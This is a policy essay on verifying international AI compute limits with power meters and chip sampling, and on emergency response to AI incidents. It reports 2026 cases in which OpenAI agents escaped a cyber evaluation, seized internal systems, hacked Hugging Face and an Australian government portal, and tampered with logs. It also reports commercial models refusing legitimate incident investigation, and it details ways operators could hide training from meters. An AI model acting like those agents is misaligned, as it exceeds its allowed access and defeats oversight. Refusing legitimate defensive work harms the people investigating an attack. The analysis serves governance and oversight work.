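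These results are strong, but they come from one chip on a test bench. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, and Gargiulo and Kulp were adjusting existing models rather than training new ones. They also made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, which an operator would have no reason to do. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), checks a chip's current against the work its operator has declared, which is more useful, but it also relies on an H200.

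Even if the accuracy carried over to a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 3% error rate would mean 3,000 wrong labels in every five-second sample. Longer observation would remove many of these errors. But probes on every chip would be expensive, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect they would need guards on site.

### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the building's main supply would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the fact that thousands of chips training one model compute together, then pause to exchange results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second. When the chips only answer prompts, their work overlaps irregularly, so power use doesn't follow this regular cycle.

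The beat drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and which chip is slowest changes. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint tone as its pitch changes. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, as long as each reading is an average over no more than half a second.

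A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period is too high for continuous use. With 288 periods in a day, a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, and sixty would set off about 173. Combining a whole day's readings into one test lowers the rate to about 0.1% per test. Inspectors running one such test a day at each of the sixty sites would get about 22 false alarms a year, which a team of 44 could probably handle.

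Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training, most of which barely affected the detection method. The exception was varying the amount of work in each step so widely that the beat almost disappeared. The most successful version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of observation still detected 87% of these runs. A small model of 30 million parameters trained this way needed 93% more computing to perform equally well. With the same increase, the 145-day run above would take about 280 days, but nobody knows whether the result would hold for a model much larger than the one tested.

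A well-funded operator could use a large battery instead. It would charge while the chips paused and discharge while they worked, so the meter would show a steady power draw and training would not slow down. The battery wouldn't look suspicious, because grid operators dislike large, rapid swings in demand and may want data centres to smooth them. Inspectors could respond by putting a second meter between the battery and the chips.

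The meter can also produce false alarms about honest operators, since some computing other than training also follows a regular pattern. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect those too, but it would not show whether they were within the size limit.

A larger weakness is that all the power readings came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated readings for training on published measurements but had to construct those for ordinary AI use themselves. They plan to test the method on many real chips but do not yet have the hardware, and companies keep their facility-scale measurements confidential.

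### How much computing a power meter can miss

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation it uses. Each operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose an operator declares work that could legitimately use anywhere from 100 to 130 megawatt-hours. If it runs the work as efficiently as possible, it uses 100 and can use the remaining 30 for a hidden job. The verifier reads 130 on the meter, which is within the expected range. The hidden job can be larger if the operator runs it in a format that uses less energy per operation. In general, the maximum number of hidden operations is the leftover energy divided by the least energy a hidden operation can use, or the number the chips have time to run, whichever is smaller.

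Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work may use a faster one. The 116% is a cautious upper limit that real schedules might never reach, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

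If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much energy it needs, an operator can hide less computing capacity, in the strictest case 5.9%. In the example with 100,000 chips, an operator who hid 41% of capacity could finish the forbidden run in a little under a year. An operator who hid 5.9% would need nearly seven years, by which time the model would be of little interest.

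### Checking chips at random

Inspectors could sample chips as well as computing jobs. Suppose an agreement requires each of the 100,000 chips to carry a tamper-evident monitoring device, and the operator has interfered with 1% of the devices. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that none of their devices has been tampered with is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that has. They would need to check about the same number in a data centre ten times as large.

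The method is much weaker against an operator who tampers with fewer chips.

| Chips tampered with, out of 100,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 500 (0.5%) | 78% | About 600 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% | About 26,000 |

How much this matters depends on the agreement's compute limit. At the speed assumed above, 100 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, but inspectors could safely ignore the chips if the agreement banned only runs of 5 × 10²⁶.

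The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' test detects every tampered chip they check. If it missed half of them, checking 300 chips would give the inspectors a 78% chance of detecting tampering instead of 95%. As with the jobs, they would also need a complete list to draw from, and a chip in an undeclared building would not be on it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists secure, private and affordable ways of checking hardware among the preparations that governments still need to make.

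### Misuse of a finished model

Power readings and chip checks would do little about the misuse of a model that has already been trained. A criminal who asks such a model to write malicious software uses the same chips in the same way as any other customer. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 also used trained models, so a power meter would probably have shown ordinary activity throughout the attack.

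Altering a finished model can also be quick. Removing its safeguards takes further training, but far less than the original run. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit for further training, 10²³ operations, in about 42 minutes. A thousand chips could reach it in three days and would need only 1.4 megawatts. To catch this kind of danger, governments need evaluations, the provider's logs and good security for the weights.

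### What middle powers could supply now

Researchers most urgently need somewhere to test the instruments. Kimpson and colleagues lack a chance to measure thousands of chips training one model, which a government with a large computer could give them. The Australian proposal for voluntary pilots in commercial data centres would help, but a government could start sooner with a public supercomputer, which several middle powers own. It could run known training jobs, try to disguise some of them, and publish the readings so that researchers elsewhere could look for better disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp have already released their 1,610 recordings, including 680 of disguised training, so a university in Kenya, for example, could work on the problem without owning any H200 chips.

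New data centres offer a second opportunity, because fitting a meter during construction is easier than persuading an operator to accept one later. A host state could require a meter close enough to the chips that a battery could not hide the regular fluctuations in their power draw, and perhaps make this a condition of connection to the grid. Grid operators might welcome the readings for their own reasons, much as Geoscience Australia uses data from nuclear-test monitoring stations to detect earthquakes (CTBTO).

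The host would also need to limit what the instruments record. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies in which attackers used physical signals like these to recover a model's design, its weights or its users' text. A foreign company could object to a fast probe for that reason, just as it would to an inspector reading its code. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the number of readings 256-fold, and the meter for a whole building needs only two readings a second. An agreement could set a maximum rate of readings and let the company examine the meter.

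Instruments in Canada or Norway could show whether a foreign developer had moved a large training run there to avoid inspection at home, but not what happens in Texas or Inner Mongolia. This would be a modest but necessary contribution under an agreement between the United States and China, since inspections in those two countries are much less effective if their companies can rent chips in a third.

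Governments could also contribute records of who imports, resells and hosts advanced chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out methods for checking compliance with US export controls that governments could put in place in about a year. Inspectors could draw their random sample from the same kind of records. Customs services in trading centres such as Singapore and the Netherlands would be particularly useful contributors. The records would still miss smuggled chips and any that China makes for its own use.

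Satellite analysis would help find buildings missing from the list of declared sites. Canada operates radar satellites, and the Finnish company ICEYE sells radar images that show construction through cloud and at night. Analysts could check new substations and cooling plants against the list and report unexplained ones to inspectors. A middle power's analysts would add a second opinion to American and Chinese intelligence, and other members could examine the images themselves, as they can with data from the nuclear monitoring stations.

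Research funding is the easiest contribution to make and possibly the most valuable at this stage. Much of the recent evidence comes from a small group of researchers and a few types of Nvidia chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* sensibly argues for combining technical tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. But Amodo has a commercial interest in the field and also supplied the equipment for Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements. A public laboratory that repeated the tests on other hardware, including Chinese processors, would show whether the results hold more widely. Shih and colleagues stress that both governments would need to trust the research behind any tool they adopt. The governments might trust it more easily if a third country had paid for part of it and published everything.

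None of this has to wait for a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system first, with enough authority behind it that governments can close the gaps quickly once they want to. The nuclear monitoring stations developed in much the same way and now work well, even though the test-ban treaty still isn't in force, but they took a long time to build. Australia completed its last one, at Davis Station in Antarctica, in 2018, according to DFAT's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The UN had adopted the treaty 22 years earlier. A power meter is far easier to install than an infrasound array in Antarctica, but someone still has to show that it works on a real data centre.

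## Emergency teams and company resources: what could be contributed in a crisis

After monitoring equipment raises an alarm, people still have to find out what happened, stop it and warn whoever is affected. People who want the frontier states and companies to lead doubt that outsiders can do much of this, because the developer holds the logs and controls the model. Their critics reply that a developer has little incentive to investigate its own accident thoroughly, and that the victims may be in another country. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, which gave both sides some evidence.

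Neither victim could call an international AI emergency team, because there was none. Such teams do exist for cyber attacks and epidemics, and governments put one together within months to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

### Four ways of lending emergency help

| Arrangement | Who supplies the staff | Who may call on it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams | A group of EU states led by Lithuania, which lend government specialists | EU states, EU bodies and partner countries, if the group agrees | Each state pays for its own people |
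| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private security firms with contracts signed in advance | EU governments and institutions, and some associated countries | The EU budget, with €36 million over three years |
| Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) | More than 250 health institutes, laboratories, universities and aid groups | A country with an outbreak, through the World Health Organization (WHO) | The institutions usually pay salaries, and the WHO usually pays travel costs |
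| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons, 2013–14 | The UN and the OPCW, plus navies, ships' crews and waste companies | Nobody; the UN Security Council and the OPCW set it up once Syria had agreed to disarm | Trust funds filled by governments, plus loans of ships and ports |

A rapid response team has about eight to twelve specialists. Ukraine asked for one in February 2022, and Lithuania announced on 22 February that a team would help. Russia invaded two days later, before the team could travel. Later that year, a team went to Moldova to look for weaknesses in government networks. The members train together, which saves time in an emergency, but a team this small can only support a country's own defenders. Members' governments may also want them at home if the same attack hits several countries at once.

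The Cybersecurity Reserve reduces that risk by paying companies to be available. The EU created it under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it. A government with a serious incident applies to ENISA, which should answer within 48 hours. Governments can use any prepaid hours not needed for emergencies for tests and other preparation. Moldova appears to have been the first country outside the EU to benefit, around its parliamentary election in September 2025. An AI reserve could work the same way, using firms that know how to read the logs of AI agents. Some of those firms also work for AI developers, so the reserve would have to check for conflicts of interest before each assignment.

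GOARN relies on experts who stay at their own institutions until they are needed. In March 2003, during the outbreak of the lung disease SARS, the WHO linked eleven laboratories in nine countries. The laboratories compared results daily by telephone and on a secure website, and identified the virus within about a month. Specialists who travelled to China were delayed. Their team reached Beijing in late March but had to wait until April for permission to visit Guangdong, the province where the outbreak had started. The laboratories achieved a great deal without moving anybody, which supports the case for leaving experts in their national institutes. But they had virus samples to work on, and AI investigators would similarly need logs.

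The Syrian operation shows how states can contribute whatever they have. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the most dangerous ones from the port of Latakia in the first half of 2014, and warships from several countries, including Russia and China, protected the cargo ships. Italy lent a port where crews moved about 600 tonnes of the chemicals to an American ship, which neutralised them at sea. Companies in Finland, Britain and the United States, and a state-owned one in Germany, disposed of other chemicals and the American ship's liquid waste. States could also refuse to help, as Albania did after street protests, when it declined to let the chemicals be destroyed on its territory.

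However, the mission removed only what Syria had declared, and OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017. An AI emergency team would have the same problem if it had to rely on a developer's own list of the models and computers involved.

### Who noticed the breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, has the fullest chronology. The table's last column is a judgment about what a shared team might have contributed at each step.

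| Date in 2026 | What people knew and did | What a shared team could have added |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that it need not stop | A second opinion, if OpenAI had been obliged to report the alert |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes cyber evaluations two days later | An outside check of the repairs before the tests restarted |
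| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detects them and cuts off their access | Investigators, and computers known to be clean |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected | A request to every developer to search its logs |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. The two companies compare evidence and find the connection, and OpenAI stops the evaluations | A faster comparison, and warnings to other organisations |
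| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | An independent account for foreign governments |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model and its relatives, then finds one more version and shuts that down too | Confirmation that no copy was still running |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team had seen an agent make forbidden internet connections as early as May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another.

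An emergency team can help only if someone calls it, and the staff who saw no need to stop a test on 27 June would have been very unlikely to call an international body about it. A fixed rule would work better than leaving the decision to staff. For example, developers could be required to notify the team whenever a model takes control of a system outside its task. The events of 5 July would clearly have met that condition, six days before agents entered Hugging Face.

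Hugging Face did not need OpenAI, the agents' developer, to stop the attack. It cut the agents off a week before anyone linked them to OpenAI. But agents kept breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and only OpenAI could stop them there. The case for frontier leadership therefore holds at the source of an attack, but only partly at its target.

A shared team could probably have helped most with identifying the source. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies did not make the connection until 20 July. If a common contact point had sent all developers a list of suspicious addresses and accounts on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day. This would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have prevented the further break-ins at OpenAI on 19 July.

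Hugging Face's analysts also had trouble getting AI models to help them examine more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The work took hours instead of days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, according to a series of OpenAI updates (2026).

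A middle power could keep a suitable AI model ready on a public supercomputer, test it in advance and lend it to victims, such as hospitals or small ministries, that would lack the computers and engineers to run one themselves. This would cost little compared with the other contributions discussed here and would not need a frontier developer's permission.

A contact point would also be fairly cheap. Staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. If each person is on duty for 1,600 hours a year, two desks need eleven people. At the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors, they would cost between $0.9 million and $1.4 million a year. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised early warning systems for serious incidents, and a staffed desk would be a practical way to start.

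### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

After the breach, OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the arrangement.

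OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they saw dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the later dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
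- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour, a question OpenAI had asked for

The three investigators read transcripts with the help of AI, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

The investigation's scope left out much of what a foreign government would want to know, including OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. So although the investigators could describe in great detail what the agents did in July, they could not judge how OpenAI had handled the alert of 27 June.

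Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, then supplied more than it had originally planned after the investigators pointed out gaps, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts.

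The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A shared team should be able to run models from several developers on the same evidence and compare the results.

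The analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $67,000 a day. At that rate, a month-long investigation would cost $2 million in computing alone. An international reserve with as much money as the EU's, about €12 million a year, could afford a few such investigations annually.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the findings on the forum LessWrong, wanted a neutral investigator to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents. The board's method would suit AI quite well. The manufacturer and the airline lend engineers who work under the board's direction, but the board alone determines the probable cause. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built it may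 send a representative. Under the same rules, Australia would have led the investigation in the Medicare case, the United States would have sent a representative, and OpenAI would have supplied engineers and logs.

### The Medicare portal and the 83-day delay

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

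OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency), and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September.

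Australia waited 83 days for a warning. OpenAI apparently had not recorded the breach for the first 54 days, and after recording it took another 29 to tell the victim. A shared team could have done little about the first delay unless it had been reading OpenAI's logs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

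The 29-day delay was avoidable. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he apologised and told the hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Since governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, states have had to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, Australia would have heard by about 13 August.

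Australia itself was responsible for what happened in the nine days after the email. A contact point with an up-to-date list of officials could have phoned the signals directorate and the AI Safety Institute on the first day. The institute became involved late, even though it was the body with contacts at frontier developers. A minister's adviser suggested informing it partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

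Governments do not always want openness either. The head of cyber security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. If a shared team needed consent from both the company and the victim before warning other countries, either one could block the warning.

The damage seems to have been small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Biometric Update reports that a government review found no access to sensitive personal data. The case is good evidence about slow notification but provides little evidence about how outsiders would cope with a fast-moving emergency.

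### What companies could contribute

Logs are the most urgent contribution, because a developer may overwrite them and agents may tamper with them. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out more serious changes. A developer could send a sealed copy of the relevant logs to an outside custodian within hours and settle later who may read them.

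Searching the logs takes far more computing than most governments could provide. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review around 50 petabytes of data, at more than US$500,000 a day, Information Age reports. The Australian AI Safety Institute's annual budget would pay for about ten days of this. The developer would have to supply most of the compute, while outsiders would choose what to look for and check a sample of the results.

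Investigators may also need access to the model to test whether it repeats the behaviour. OpenAI withheld the main model from METR and, it said, from its own researchers. This was a reasonable precaution just after an attack, but it prevented the most direct test. The developer could instead keep one copy on isolated computers for investigators to use under supervision.

A shutdown can take several days even when the developer wants to act, as it did at OpenAI. The company stopped the evaluations on 20 July, the day it found the connection, but training and use of the main model continued until 25 July, and the last related version ran until 29 July. A developer should know in advance where every copy of a model is running, and a shared team could rehearse a shutdown with it once a year. Who may request a shutdown also needs to be settled, since a developer would probably want confirmation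 from its own government before interrupting a service with millions of users at a foreign official's request.

Companies that do not train frontier models have other things to offer and other reasons for caution.

| Type of company | Useful in an emergency | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Logs, the model, researchers who know it, compute, shutdown | It may be at fault, and fears lawsuits and loss of secrets |
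| Cloud company | Network records, clean computers, power to cut off a customer's servers | The developer may be a large customer, or the cloud company may own part of it |
| Security firm | Investigators on call, forensic tools, reports of similar attacks | It may already work for the developer or want to |
| Smaller AI company | Open-weight models, test software, specialists in a language or an industry | It may depend on a larger company for compute, or compete with it |

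CrowdStrike, a large American security firm, helped OpenAI check its findings as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers. This arrangement is common after a breach, but it can keep much of the work confidential. CrowdStrike could serve a shared team well if it had no current contract with the developer under investigation.

One network already brings some of these companies together. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French organisation that convenes governments, companies and civil society, launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) on 8 July. Experts from Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense, WithSecure, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance contribute to it, along with several civil-society groups. (The launch statement refers to an older Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace, which is separate from the AI declaration of November 2026.)

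Contributors to INTAiC will combine evidence of how attackers use AI into regular, comparable assessments. They will also look for new ways to organise and fund independent testing of models with cyber abilities. The network had planned to present its first results in Paris on 10 and 11 November.

Security firms see attacks on many customers, so their evidence could reveal a pattern that no single developer would notice. But INTAiC is not an emergency team, and its emphasis on misuse could lead it to miss accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where no human attacker had misused the model. INTAiC would be more useful to a shared operation if it also collected reports of such accidents and if more frontier developers took part.

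### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside testers with continuing access inside a frontier developer. They could speed up the early response to an emergency because they would already know the company's systems. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

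Anthropic announced its first detailed terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions without revealing what was removed.

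METR has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire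 will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to thezvi, the evaluators do not have access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its promises under the White House Accord. The evaluators may still produce valuable research, but six people with a fixed assignment would probably not have seen the alert of 27 June or had the right to act on it.

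In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Security companies sell audits, so Krell has an interest in larger ones, but a team of six could not keep two desks staffed around the clock.

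### Conflicts of interest and possible remedies

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Faculty criticised Anthropic severely, Accenture might lose much more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

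Pooled funding would remove that problem. Frontier developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the compute they use, and an independent board would choose and pay the evaluators. Middle powers could add money in return for seats on the board. The fund would also support evaluators who now rely on donations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the sector lacks a viable way to pay for itself (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

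Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from the computing credits, but it acknowledges in a footnote that it needs good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A pooled fund would not change this pressure as long as the developer could decide whether to let the evaluators back in, so the board would also need a right to send them, based on a law or a binding contract.

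Rotating evaluators would help limit the personal ties that develop when people share an office for years. Regulators periodically replace the resident examiners at large banks, and an AI fund could similarly move evaluators to another company every year or two, a few at a time so that each team kept some experience. Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company employees watch them at work. Rotation could still work under the first measure if evaluators took a short break between companies. The second could discourage staff from speaking openly, so the employees watching evaluators should at least stay out of interviews.

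There may not be enough evaluators to rotate, since METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. National AI institutes could lend some of their staff, who would return with useful knowledge. Their governments would have to accept limits on what these staff could report during the loan.

Reuters reports that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic both still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. OpenAI says it wants to redact confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

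Unusually, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing. But a government deciding whether to disconnect a system would need the information itself. The evaluators could send an unredacted version to a few national institutes and publish the rest after a fixed period, such as 30 days, to allow time for repairs.

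Staff must also be willing to talk to investigators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an investigator. A legal guarantee that nobody can be fired for answering an authorised investigator's questions would help more than any company policy.

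Mandatory incident reporting would address the delay in the Medicare case. Australia is considering it for AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. METR has proposed that companies track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers breaking out of tests, faking results or otherwise acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

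The law could require a short notice within 24 hours and a full account a month later. Both would go to the affected organisation and the shared contact point, so that one unread message would not delay the response. The law would also have to define which incidents are serious enough to report, because a contact point with eleven staff could not investigate them all. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The reporting duty should also cover embedded evaluators. If they saw an attack in progress, their contracts should let them call the contact point immediately, without the developer's permission.

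## Where military and peacekeeping comparisons fail for software

Peacekeeping is the most familiar example of governments lending people and equipment to a shared mission. According to figures from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cited in Peoples' Review's *Peacekeeping missions hit by funding crunch, conflicts* (2026), 78,633 people were serving in 58 peace operations at the end of 2025, and the ten largest troop contributors were all countries of the Global South. Supporters of an international AI corps with members from Kenya or Uruguay can cite these figures as evidence that such states will contribute. Sceptics doubt that a system designed for sending soldiers to a fixed place would be much use against a program that can run anywhere.

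### How the UN obtains its forces

The UN has no army. A mission starts with a mandate, a Security Council resolution that sets out the mission's tasks and how long it will last. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto the resolution. The UN then asks governments for contingents, units of soldiers or police who follow a UN commander's operational orders but remain under their own country's discipline.

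Governments choose whether to send peacekeepers, so a lot depends on opinion at home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May on doubts among Indonesians about sending troops to the Gaza stabilisation force under President Trump's Board of Peace. Indonesia had lost four peacekeepers in the UN's Lebanon mission, and its economy was faltering. AI specialists would seldom risk their lives, but their employers would still have to release them for the work.

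The host government and the other main parties must consent to a UN mission. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN force in Sinai to leave, and war with Israel began less than three weeks later. Peacekeepers must also be impartial, which means applying the mandate equally to every side, though they can still respond to violations. They may use force only to defend themselves or the mandate, which in many recent missions includes protecting civilians.

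Contributors often add national caveats, which limit how a commander may use their people or equipment. In the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the north, away from the heaviest fighting in the south. A commander with 5,000 soldiers may therefore have far fewer to send where they are most needed.

### Payment for soldiers and equipment

The UN pays each contributing government the same monthly amount per soldier, whatever that government pays its own troops. A UN resolution set the amount at $1,448 from July 2022 and left training, vaccination and health care before deployment to the contributors.

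The United Nations reports that the General Assembly's budget committee approved an updated single rate on 30 June 2026, which the Assembly then adopted. The UN's official summary, *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*, does not give the new amount, but it is probably close to the old one. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 29th plenary meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript, a survey of ten contributors had put their average cost at $1,474.68, only 1.8% above the old rate. Those ten countries supply more than half of the people in the UN's military and police units.

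The UN's flat rate of $1,448 a month per soldier would not work for AI specialists, although it is simple and avoids arguments about whose soldiers are worth more. It comes to $17,376 a year, while a senior frontier engineer may earn $500,000, about 29 times as much. The UN also pays for roughly similar infantry units, whereas an AI operation might need one person who can read training code and twenty who can count chips. The AI operation would need several rates, or it could repay each lender's actual salary costs up to a limit.

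Contributors usually bring their own vehicles, generators and field hospitals, and the UN reimburses them for these separately, at rates that governments renegotiate every three years. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 30th plenary meeting* (2026), about 280 delegates from 80 countries took part in the 2026 review and agreed to raise the rates by 1.58%. They also recommended paying for most support vehicles and generators according to use, the first major change to the system since it began in 1996. Payment by use would suit lent computing power well, because data centres already measure its use in chip-hours.

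The UN does not always pay peacekeeping contributors on time. At the end of April 2026, it had paid what it owed for troops in active missions but still owed $483 million for their equipment. casquebleu's *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained* describes how the UN postpones payments to contributors when it runs short of cash. Rich governments can wait more easily than poor ones. A Kenyan institute that lent its only good computers to an AI operation might be unable to replace them while it waited for payment.

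### The observers in Sinai

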